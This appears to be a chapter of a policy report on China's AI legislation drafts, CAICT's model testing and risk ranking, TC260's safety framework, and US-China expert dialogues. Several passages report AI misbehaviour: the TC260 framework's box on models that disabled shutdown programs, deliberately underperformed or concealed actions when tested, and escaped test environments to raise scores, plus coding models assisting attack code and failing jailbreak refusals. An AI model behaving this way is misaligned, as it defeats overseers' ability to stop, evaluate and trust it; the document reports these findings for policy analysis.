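In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT drew worldwide attention, the State Council quietly announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). In August, a group led by Zhou Hui, an internet law specialist at CASS's Institute of Law, published a full draft law that legislators could borrow from. Concordia AI organised the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

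The draft's main tool is a "negative list". Officials would list the AI products and services that need a permit, and developers of anything else would only have to register it. This would spare most companies a long approval process, but it relies on officials to recognise a dangerous kind of system before somebody releases one.

Zhou Hui's group revised the draft in April 2024 and again in March 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the third version keeps licences for high-risk uses and has lenient rules for open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. Developers of open-source models could train them on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opted out. Another clause would protect companies from copyright claims under certain conditions. The government would also have to review existing rules and change or abolish those that hindered innovation or made AI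 less safe.

The most useful addition for safety is whistleblower protection. An employee could report, for example, that a company had deliberately distorted the results of a safety assessment. Companies and central government departments would each need a channel for such reports, and the law would punish retaliation. Because reports would go to the company or the state, the clause would do more to inform regulators than the public.

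A rival draft by Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, appeared in 2024. It sets out situations in which the developer, provider or user of an AI tool is liable for its misuse. It allows training on copyrighted material in most cases and protects the intellectual property in work that people make with AI's help. Zhang teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, and Yang teaches at a law university in Xi'an.

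Zhang also favours open-source AI, but with conditions. In May 2025 she and He Jiaxin proposed exempting open-source developers from some liability and from duties such as registering their algorithms. To qualify, a developer would have to make no money from the model, release more than its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), build in no backdoors, publish a risk assessment and fix flaws users reported. AI Safety in China doubted that developers could meet all these conditions, since monitoring or repairing a model after release may be impossible. The condition on making money could also exclude companies such as DeepSeek, which sells access to its open models.

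Two more university groups proposed AI laws in 2026. Chen Kun and colleagues at Nanjing University published a much shorter "basic law" in April, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chen had earlier proposed a basic law alongside separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. In October, four institutes, three of them part of Zhejiang University, released a draft that covers everyday disputes, such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance checks, too many prior approvals and the burden on small firms.

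| Draft | Published | Form | Control of risk | Help for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASS (Zhou Hui) | August 2023, revised 2024 and 2025 | About 30 pages | Permits for high-risk uses, whistleblower protection | Opt-out rule for training open-source models |
| Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun | 2024 | About 30 pages | Liability for developers, providers and users | Copyrighted training data allowed in most cases |
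| Nanjing (Chen Kun) | April 2026 | 13 pages | Banned uses and a broad list of high-risk ones | Details left to later rules |
| Zhejiang | October 2026 | – | Rules to protect users' rights | Fewer repeated checks and prior approvals |

The Nanjing draft bans large-scale unlawful surveillance and has a set of articles restricting the state's use of AI. Chinese legal scholars can evidently publish proposals to limit the government, at least when they write in general terms and leave the details to the government.

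### What happened to the AI law

In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council said it was preparing a draft AI Law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In its 2025 plan, it mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Zhang Linghan argued in two newspaper essays that the law had not stalled. She expected the state to first add AI clauses to existing laws, for example on assisted driving in the road traffic law, then issue small, targeted rules, and eventually pass a comprehensive law.

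The position was odd for someone who had already drafted a whole law, but events have mostly supported it. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article promises state support for research and better monitoring of risks, but it puts no new duties on developers.

Early signals in 2026 about a unified AI law were mixed. In April, two articles in state media called such a law premature or unwise because the technology changes too quickly. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) described another article, by an official in the legislature's research office, as signalling new priorities while keeping to earlier thinking. On 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. The legislature's plan, published the same day, was more cautious, providing for research and drafting but setting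 no date for any debate.

In June, the journalist Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that a growing number of court cases involving AI had strengthened calls for a comprehensive legal framework.

Officials have since sounded keener on an AI law. A spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised faster progress on an "AI Law", according to 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another commission official spoke of "foundational" and comprehensive legislation, and of separate laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin noted that China still had no national AI law. A justice ministry official made a similar appeal at a conference that Beijing News covered, and a senior prosecutor promised to help advance "the AI law" in China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth*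 (2026).

None of these officials gave a date. Cities and provinces are also writing AI rules. In October, the state magazine Outlook presented these as exploratory work for national rules. The four expert drafts have given officials many clauses to choose from, but until the government publishes its own draft, outsiders cannot tell whether it has used any of them.

### Zhou Hui's emergency brake

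In late 2025 Zhou Hui made a much bolder proposal in a journal essay, which AI Safety in China summarised. Zhou wanted the State Council to have the legal power to suspend work on AI that could threaten human survival.

Zhou began by criticizing China's AI rules as a patchwork of broad principles, sector-specific rules and low-ranking regulations, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. Zhou called for a single law that would cover AI systems from design to retirement, promote development, prevent harm, and stop AI from unduly expanding the power of public and private bodies. Zhou also argued that China needed such a law to gain influence over global rules.

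Zhou did not think a general law would be enough. He cited leading AI scientists who warn that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims could threaten human survival, and proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology. The Council could use this power only under strict conditions, to prevent officials from abusing it.

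The Chinese state can already stop a company when it wants to. Regulators had ByteDance's news app removed from app stores, for example. But Zhou's proposal would also cover development, whereas China's current rules mainly apply to companies that offer AI services and exempt research, so they might not cover a laboratory that trained a dangerous model for its own use. The proposal's triggers would also restrain the government, because a company could argue that officials had not met the law's conditions.

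Much would depend on how legislators wrote those conditions. If the State Council had to wait for proof that a system threatened humanity, it would probably act too late. If an official's worry were enough, officials could use the power against any company that had angered someone influential. A measurable warning sign would work better, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission. But someone would have to test for it, and no Chinese evaluator has clear authority over the most capable models.

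Zhou admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law at all. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a 2024 journal symposium edited by Yang Jianjun and colleagues, had described support for faster legislation as the mainstream academic view, while acknowledging disputes over the law's aims, structure and rules. Its contributors included the people who led work on both draft laws, so it was not a good measure of opinion. Zhou had good reason to claim a consensus if there was one, so his admission is more believable.

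### The drafters' joint article

In 2025, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan co-wrote an article in *Science* with Fu Hongyu of Alibaba, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and others. According to Concordia AI, they argued for harmonising and simplifying China's AI rules, possibly through a single law.

They also defended the existing system, writing that it helps innovation because it focuses on companies that provide AI services and exempts scientific research and the release of open-source models. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release open models and benefit from that exemption, so their employees' approval is unsurprising.

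The passages on danger are more interesting, because in them the group asked something of the employers. It accepted that misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks", suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and asked Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that their most advanced systems are safe. None of this would bind DeepSeek, but foreign regulators and customers could hold the company to it as a published standard.

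The article and Zhou's essay reached the newsletter's readers about a month apart. The *Science* article told foreign scientists that Chinese regulation was good for innovation but could be simpler. Zhou's essay, read by Chinese lawyers, described it as fragmented and badly enforced. Both descriptions can be true, and scholars everywhere adjust their tone for a foreign audience, but a foreign reader who relied on the *Science* article alone would underestimate how dissatisfied one of its main authors was.

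### A slower route from the same institute

Zhi Zhenfeng also works at CASS's Institute of Law and edits an annual review of internet law. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi recommended passing laws for particular sectors first and a unified AI law only when conditions were ready.

Zhi gave three reasons. Small, quick rules had already worked on algorithms, generative AI and facial recognition. AI is used so differently across industries that a law for all of them might contain little but vague principles. Court cases and local experiments could provide evidence for a later national law. The right time for that law would depend on how well legislators understood the technology, its uses in industry and existing regulation.

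For the next three to five years, Zhi wanted clearer rules on training data and data ownership, and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, providers and users. Zhi said algorithm registration and safety assessments should eventually move from ministry regulations into higher-ranking law. Zhi also asked for sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules, and for tolerance of honest mistakes. Zhi did not mention threats to human survival or a power to suspend AI work in the interview.

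Zhou and Zhi both want higher-ranking rules and, eventually, a comprehensive law, but they disagree about how soon to act. Zhou thinks AI's risks affect the whole system and require early action, while Zhi thinks a law that comes too early will be empty. Zhi has the better case on most everyday problems, such as who pays when a chatbot gives bad advice, because courts can learn from each case. Zhou's argument is much stronger for a disaster that can happen only once, because there would be no later case in which to apply what courts learned.

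Many others share Zhi's view. One scholar, writing for Fudan University's AI centre, recommended "moving fast in small steps" in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). The State Council's 2026 plan is compatible with both views because it promises comprehensive legislation and separate laws on data, computing power and important uses of AI. Zhi could therefore argue for the slower route two months after the plan came out without contradicting it.

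The English version of the interview, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), combined Zhi's answers with those of Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, without showing who said what. A foreign reader could easily attribute Dai's words to CASS. The English version also left out Zhi's statement that China's progress had come under the party's unified leadership.

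### A call for official talks at Davos

CASS's international relations specialists write about AI mostly as a problem between governments. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, director of the international politics programme at the academy's National Institute for Global Strategy, called for China and the United States to revive their official dialogue on AI.

The two governments had held one round of talks on AI, in May 2024. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Concordia AI reports that the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. Unofficial meetings continued, but Zhao wanted officials to take part because only they can commit a government to anything.

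Four months later Xi and Trump agreed to restart government talks. Zhao's appeal may have helped a little, but Xi had told Trump the previous autumn that the two countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, and other Chinese experts were also urging cooperation. Zhao may have believed in the appeal. A CASS scholar who repeats a leader's hint at Davos can also show foreigners that the offer is serious and find out how they respond.

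The American aim was narrower than the Chinese experts' hopes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would try to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which would include terrorists and criminals. The Chinese announcement did not include an agenda.

### AI and state power on a Marxist website

The academy's Marxism Research Network has carried a very different kind of essay, available in an unofficial English translation. *AI Empowerment of National Security*, by Zhu, treats AI mainly as something that strengthens states and changes the balance of power between them. The author may be Zhu Qichao, who is well known for his work on defence technology at the military's National University of Defense Technology. If so, the essay is better evidence of what the academy's Marxists choose to circulate than of what they write themselves.

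Zhu rejected two common approaches, which treat AI either as a mere tool for security agencies or mainly as a new threat. In the essay, Zhu proposed looking at three things together.

The first is the state's capacity to govern. Zhu expected AI to combine data from many sources and warn officials of dangers in advance, so they would no longer have to react after the event. In some situations, such as blocking a cyberattack, AI systems already take part in decisions.

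Zhu's second concern is the balance between algorithms and political control. Zhu is unexpectedly frank about why officials need help. They receive more information than they can absorb, the bureaucracy filters and distorts what reaches them, and they are prone to groupthink. Zhu argues that AI could correct some of this, but that the political system must keep control through reviews of algorithms and constant supervision.

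The third is power between countries. Zhu argued that AI widens the gap between strong and weak states, and that countries that depend on foreign technology become more vulnerable. Zhu also accused certain major powers of using AI to preserve their dominance. Yet most of the essay's examples of success are American, including the data company Palantir and several Pentagon projects, and Zhu cited a report by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with approval.

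The essay's diagnosis of bureaucracy is its best part, but its remedy is doubtful. A leader who dislikes bad news can ignore a machine as easily as an official. China's national standards also call for providers of generative AI to filter training data and output for violations of "core socialist values". An adviser built on such a model would share some of the blind spots it was meant to correct, unless the security agencies used models without those filters.

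Zhu discussed the technical dangers that people may be unable to explain an algorithm's decision and that groups of AI systems may behave in ways nobody predicted. Zhu proposed better technology for explaining and verifying AI systems so that the state could use them safely. Zhou Hui proposed dealing with the gravest dangers through a legal power to stop the work.

### Disagreement at CASS and in Western bodies

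The closest Western counterpart to Zhou Hui's group is probably the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts model laws. Its Model Penal Code of 1962 influenced the criminal law of many American states. Members debate and vote on a text before the institute adopts it, whereas the Model AI Law carries the name of a CASS research group. American states can adopt different versions of a model law, which lets people compare the results. People can now make some comparisons of this kind among Chinese cities and provinces, but a national AI law would settle the main questions for all of them.

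The Council on Foreign Relations, an American institute, is a better comparison on diplomacy. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, its expert Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. Carnegie also publishes on the talks, and Singer (2026) appears there with the institute's usual disclaimer.

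McGuire publicly advised a president on how to handle a summit before it took place, and was free to say that the president's approach was wrong. Zhao Hai's appeal followed a direction Xi had already indicated. A CASS scholar who thought the talks were a mistake would have found it much harder to say so in the week of Trump's visit.

The disagreement between Zhou and Zhi is still real. Two scholars in the same institute gave different advice about an important law under their own names, and Zhi did so after the State Council had published its plan. They were arguing about how and when to do something the leadership already wanted, as lawyers inside a Western justice ministry might, but they did so in public. Neither questioned the party's right to decide, and the reported detention of their colleague Zhu Hengpeng over private remarks about Xi gives CASS scholars a strong reason not to question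 it.

The government's own draft of an AI law would be a better test. China usually invites public comment on draft laws, and scholars often criticise individual clauses. If Zhou argued in print that the leadership had been wrong to leave an emergency brake out of the draft, CASS would look considerably more like its Western counterparts.

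## What the industry ministry's institute tests and how it ranks risks

CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, is an obvious candidate to test AI models for the warning signs that Zhou Hui's emergency brake would need. It publishes reports, including the one it wrote with CIIS, but unlike most Western think tanks, it also tests models, helps write technical standards and collects safety promises from companies. Through this work it learns things first-hand that a lawyer at CASS or an analyst at CICIR would have to accept without checking.

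### Tests, standards and company promises

Companies volunteer for CAICT's tests. For the first round of 2026, CAICT invited them to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results, according to Ding (2026), in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The products tested include coding models, AI agents and smartphones with built-in AI. CAICT recruits companies through the industry alliance it leads. Ding thinks this helps explain why CAICT updates its tests more regularly than the other Chinese testers in an earlier comparison.

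Most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, so a company that does badly loses little, and one that does well can still show its certificate to customers. This probably encourages companies to take part, but a hospital choosing a chatbot can't use the results to avoid the worst one.

CAICT also has a seat on the body that drafts national standards. In March 2026 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set up a working group just for AI safety. A group that also dealt with quantum computing had previously done most of this work. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the new group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security evaluation. At the first meeting Zhou Bowen asked members to anticipate frontier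 risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

That would be a change of direction. China's first national standards on AI security, which TC260 completed in 2025, concentrated on current harms, as AI Safety in China noted. The committee's priorities for 2026 are also mostly practical and include personal data, safety guardrails, services that imitate people, and agents.

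In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments through the industry alliance. These largely matched promises that foreign companies had already made. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentioned the Chinese commitments alongside Chinese government guidance.

DeepSeek was absent from the version of the commitments that CnAISDA reissued in 2025. Compliance was also in doubt, because none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers. Compliance was patchy in other countries too. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on the safety of agents.

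CAICT could do more than almost anyone to check whether companies keep these promises, because it tests their products. But most of its results are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which signatories scored badly.

### How CAICT ranks risks

In a November 2025 report, CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China summarised the resulting levels. One of CAICT's examples concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

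| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already appears in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes human control |
| Low | Limited in some cases | – | Proof of concept in some cases | AI applications in emerging fields |

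Suppose a shop's chatbot reveals one customer's address to another. The harm is limited, so severity is relatively low. Chatbots are widely used and leaks are common, so maturity and likelihood are both high. Together, these make the risk a medium priority.

For loss of control over AGI, the grades are reversed. CAICT graded the severity very high because the harm could be enormous, but it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Those two low grades bring the overall rating down to medium-low, below that of the leaked address.

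CAICT's summary also divides frontier risks in an odd way, into models that resist alignment with human aims and models that become self-aware. Its evidence for self-awareness includes a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which is weak evidence because computers routinely exchange data in formats that humans can't read.

The report also leaves out the danger that AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed this danger, and three days after the report came out a State Council white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals. The subject was clearly not off limits, so the omission is hard to explain.

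### Rare catastrophes

The method seems to undervalue rare catastrophes, because verbal grades hide how much worse one disaster can be than another. If, for illustration, loss of control had a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a billion people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. Hardly anyone would rank leaked addresses above that, yet a one in 100,000 chance would surely count as "low" on CAICT's scale.

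The method may also count a technology's immaturity twice, once in the likelihood grade and once in the maturity grade, which would push future dangers further down the ranking. Loss of control over AGI, for example, is unlikely in the near term largely because AGI is immature.

CAICT's order has some merit, though, because it ranks risks for governance. A regulator can act this year on a chatbot that leaks data, but nobody knows which rule would keep a much more advanced system under control. Estimates of the chance of an unprecedented disaster are also little better than guesses, and an agency that multiplied each guess by a billion deaths might never address any other risk.

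CAICT responds that loss of control needs long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI improves. This is sensible if the danger grows slowly and someone is watching for it, and it commits CAICT to revising the grades when the evidence changes. But if capabilities jump between two annual reports, a medium-low priority could become urgent before the people responsible have prepared anything.

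### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's most detailed published work concerns a danger that already exists. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source models that write code, and in November it published the full results. Nine models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

CAICT had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. It checked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for potential misuse, such as whether a model would produce malicious software. It rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high, and rated the group as a whole medium.

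The models scored poorly on misuse. People without expertise who asked for attack code got functional code in 32.7% of attempts. Some 9.5% of outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards, and only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. They also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse there.

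Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk. The results are anonymous, but Alibaba made nine of the models and Zhipu and DeepSeek made the other six, so the 11 must include at least five from Alibaba and at least two from Zhipu and DeepSeek combined. The results do not show which company made the two high-risk models.

The test measured whether the models would help, but not whether an attack would succeed. In 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied the second question with a benchmark called PACEbench. They gave seven leading models more realistic targets, including networks of several machines with working defences. The models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past the defences. The researchers concluded that AI models were not yet a significant threat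 in real attacks.

That conclusion was soon out of date, because by September 2026 TC260 was reporting that advanced models had repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own. CAICT's 2025 warning that coding models could enable large-scale autonomous cyberattacks has proved more accurate. Such attacks would also be a good example for CAICT's highest category, which lacks one, because the harm is serious, likely and already visible in current systems.

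CAICT also tests models for accuracy and forbidden content. In early 2025 it tested 15 models for hallucinations, or confident false statements, and ChinAI reported that every one had a rate above 10%. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before it answers. About 6% of the reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". A model's reasoning can contain unacceptable material even when its answer is acceptable, so a censor who checks only the answers will miss it. Western testers also read models' reasoning, but usually to look for signs of deception.

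### The 2026 benchmark

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The first version, from 2024, covered the content a model produces, its resistance to attacks and its safety in use. The new one has three additional parts:

- Frontier safety covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- Scenario safety covers particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport.
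- The third part covers newer applications, mainly agents and the platforms that run them.

This was partly a return to older concerns. The April 2024 tests had included checks for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. In 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations and coding models. Ding at first thought the benchmark had shrunk to little more than hallucinations, but corrected this after finding the coding results. AI Safety in China still says the published results narrowed in 2025.

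The 2026 results may narrow in the same way. CAICT's first results of the year covered agents that run on a user's own device. These rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new subjects, and AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test all the frontier risks and publish the results.

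Deception is also hard to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until it is over. A good score could mean that the model is honest or that it can tell when it is being tested. Outsiders will be able to judge CAICT's deception tests only if it publishes its methods as well as its scores.

### Three versions of the Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader than CAICT's benchmark. It lists the risks of AI and recommends measures that developers, companies and users can take against them. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024.

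| Version | Released | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | A first list of risks in the technology itself and in its uses, with technical measures and safety guidelines |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Fuller treatment of effects on society, such as lost jobs; misuse of open-source models; principles for grading risks and for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Closer attention to agents and robots; a risk management framework for agents; reported cases of models evading human control |

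TC260 intended its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to build agreement on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and others. In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI considered the Framework's treatment of frontier risks substantial, so the Framework has covered these risks since its first version.

Version 2.0 was better at identifying risks than at proposing remedies. It warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the warning but found the countermeasure unsatisfying, because TC260 only asked for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. Version 2.0 also predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, a subject that version 1.0 had mentioned only briefly. Its other main change was to introduce principles for grading risks, according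 to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) after a year in which companies had begun to sell agents widely. The committee wrote that AI was moving from answering questions to performing tasks, so online dangers could more easily spread to the physical world. It also noted that AI was beginning to speed up its own improvement, and urged vigilance about whether the technology could develop beyond what humans can predict and control.

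A box in the document describes three kinds of reported behaviour. Some models did not stop when a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown program to continue. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. CAICT took up a related subject, agents that exceed their authority, in an October 2026 essay.

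In November 2025 CAICT could treat loss of control as a problem for a future AGI, but by September 2026 the national standards committee was describing early forms of it in existing models. CAICT's own method therefore requires a higher grade for likelihood, and probably for maturity too. CAICT could split the risk in two, ranking agents that ignore shutdown commands near the top and a runaway AGI lower down. Its rules would allow this, but it would be a mistake if ignoring shutdown commands is an early stage of a runaway AGI.

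The Framework's grading also seems better suited to advanced AI. Its criteria include where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Greater intelligence raises an existing system's risk grade, whereas CAICT's method lowers the grade of a danger whose technology is immature. The schemes have different purposes, since the Framework matches safeguards to systems and CAICT decides which problems to tackle first, but a developer who read both could get quite different impressions of how urgent frontier risk is.

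The new version still makes innovation the first priority. It also includes a complaint that unnamed countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services, and classes this as a supply-chain risk. The word *anquan* is broad enough to cover both this trade dispute and the risk, described a few pages earlier, of a model refusing to shut down.

### Who writes the Framework and who has to follow it

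TC260 works under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC uses the committee's technical strength and the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

For version 2.0 of the Framework, the committee drew on professional institutions, research organisations and leading firms, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). For version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology among the drafting bodies. It does not name CAICT, which belongs to a different ministry. CAICT may well have contributed, since it has a seat on the committee's AI working group, but its benchmark shows its own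 views much more clearly than the Framework does.

Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the Framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a guide when they supervise products. A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk, though how much depends on the regulator.

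Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data centre, said China urgently needed regular professional tests for polluted training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. The comments appeared in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on 央广网, the website of China's national radio. Li Yangchun of the CAC's Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. CAICT could be one of those third parties, but its certificates would carry more weight if participation were mandatory.

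### The British and American testers

Geopolitechs expected a new World AI Cooperation Organization to replace CnAISDA as China's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This makes sense for diplomacy, but CAICT is a closer match to both institutions in the daily work of testing models.

The British institute is part of the government's technology department. It tests leading models, often before release, to see whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and looks for signs that they could escape human control. CAISI tests models for risks to national security and works on voluntary standards. Both began with few powers over companies and have relied heavily on companies' cooperation. CAICT needs that cooperation too, but its ministry regulates much of the industry, so companies have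 more reason to cooperate.

In the November 2025 report, CAICT compared Chinese and foreign tests and found that they use similar methods. However, foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests emphasize whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. The finding deserves some trust because a state institute had little to gain from pointing out that Chinese tests focus less on the most extreme dangers.

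Regulation explains much of the difference. A Chinese company has to clear a public chatbot with the CAC before launch, so it needs to know whether the chatbot will say something illegal. No British or American regulator checks chatbots for political content in this way, so testers there can spend more time on weapons and loss of control. The most capable models are also mostly American, so Western testers tend to see new dangers first.

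But American and Chinese tests overlap. CAISI also tested political content when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. It measured how often they repeated what it considered false or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, although a Chinese censor would be looking for answers that depart from the party's line. In China, CAICT has added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, and Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests for frontier risks in 2025.

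The two sides have even reached similar conclusions about agents. CAISI measured how readily agents built on DeepSeek's models follow malicious instructions, and Remler later used its figure at CNAS. CAICT then found in early 2026 that many of the agents it tested could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. CAICT did not compare them with American products, so it did not confirm the figure, but it found much the same weakness, which makes the American result harder to dismiss as propaganda.

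CAISI named DeepSeek, whereas CAICT usually hides the names of the companies it tests. An American agency that exposes a Chinese company's faults will look as if it is helping that company's American competitors, even when it is right. CAICT avoids such accusations, but a foreign government that wants to know which Chinese models are safe to use will learn more from CAISI's tests than from CAICT's.

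## What university centres and private groups say in dialogues with foreigners

The Chinese and American governments held no formal talks on AI risks between May 2024 and September 2026. But experts from the two countries kept meeting, and several of their proposals resemble what the governments have since agreed. University centres did much of this work on the Chinese side, with some help from private groups.

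### How unofficial meetings work

Diplomats call talks between governments track 1. Track 2 dialogues involve only people outside government, and track 1.5 dialogues include officials as well.

Many people who count as outside government are close to it. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American side at a track 2 meeting on the digital economy in October 2025. The Chinese side included Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS and vice dean of I-AIIG at Tsinghua. Staff at Chinese public universities face controls on travel and foreign contacts, so officials can influence who attends a meeting even if they don't attend it themselves. The US government also has some influence because it issues visas, and the October participants asked it to consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors.

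These meetings are usually off the record, so participants can try out an idea or admit a weakness without the press reporting it. Outsiders have to rely on what the organisers publish afterwards, which may be a signed statement, an agreement that lists the delegates but not who argued for what, or separate papers by each side. None of these binds a government. A joint text shows what both delegations could accept but little of what they argued about.

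### The main series

The talks between CISS and the Brookings Institution, which began in 2019, are the longest-running series on AI and security. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that each side has published research reports from the project and three reports on AI terminology. The work on terminology could matter in a crisis, because a warning between the two governments could do more harm than good if one takes "AI incident" to mean a data leak and the other takes it to mean a runaway agent.

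Xiao writes that Chinese and American experts have also discussed loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and ways to build confidence. R. David Edelman, an American with seven years in a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, described similar concerns about cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. They began in England in October 2023, with later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants, who have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, sign short public statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. These statements show that some of China's most prominent computer scientists fear loss of control, but not how many of their colleagues agree,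 since people who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to attend.

The digital economy dialogue has a broader membership. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened its eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The 16 Chinese participants included people from universities, industry associations and companies, and the eight Americans included investors and an insurance executive. Their conclusions appear in the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

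The participants agreed that the two countries use the word "safety" differently and that the Chinese term *anquan* does not match American usage well. They thought it more realistic, at least for now, to make the two countries' tests compatible than to write a single standard. They also proposed that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They wanted a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI companies and safety experts, protected from quarrels between the governments.

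Parts of the agreement are fairly frank. The Chinese participants accepted that their country's retaliatory controls on rare earths, which are used in magnets and electronics, could reduce its market share. The Americans accepted that the controls were hurting their chip and defence industries. The participants, who might be expected to favour track 2 talks, also concluded that such talks had become "even more indispensable".

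Chinese hosts sometimes have foreign and Chinese researchers lead a report together. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led one in 2025 for the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the CAC, China's internet regulator, helps to organise. A foreign co-leader makes such a report more credible abroad, and the link to the CAC may make it easier for Chinese officials to use.

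### What Chinese scholars proposed in May 2026

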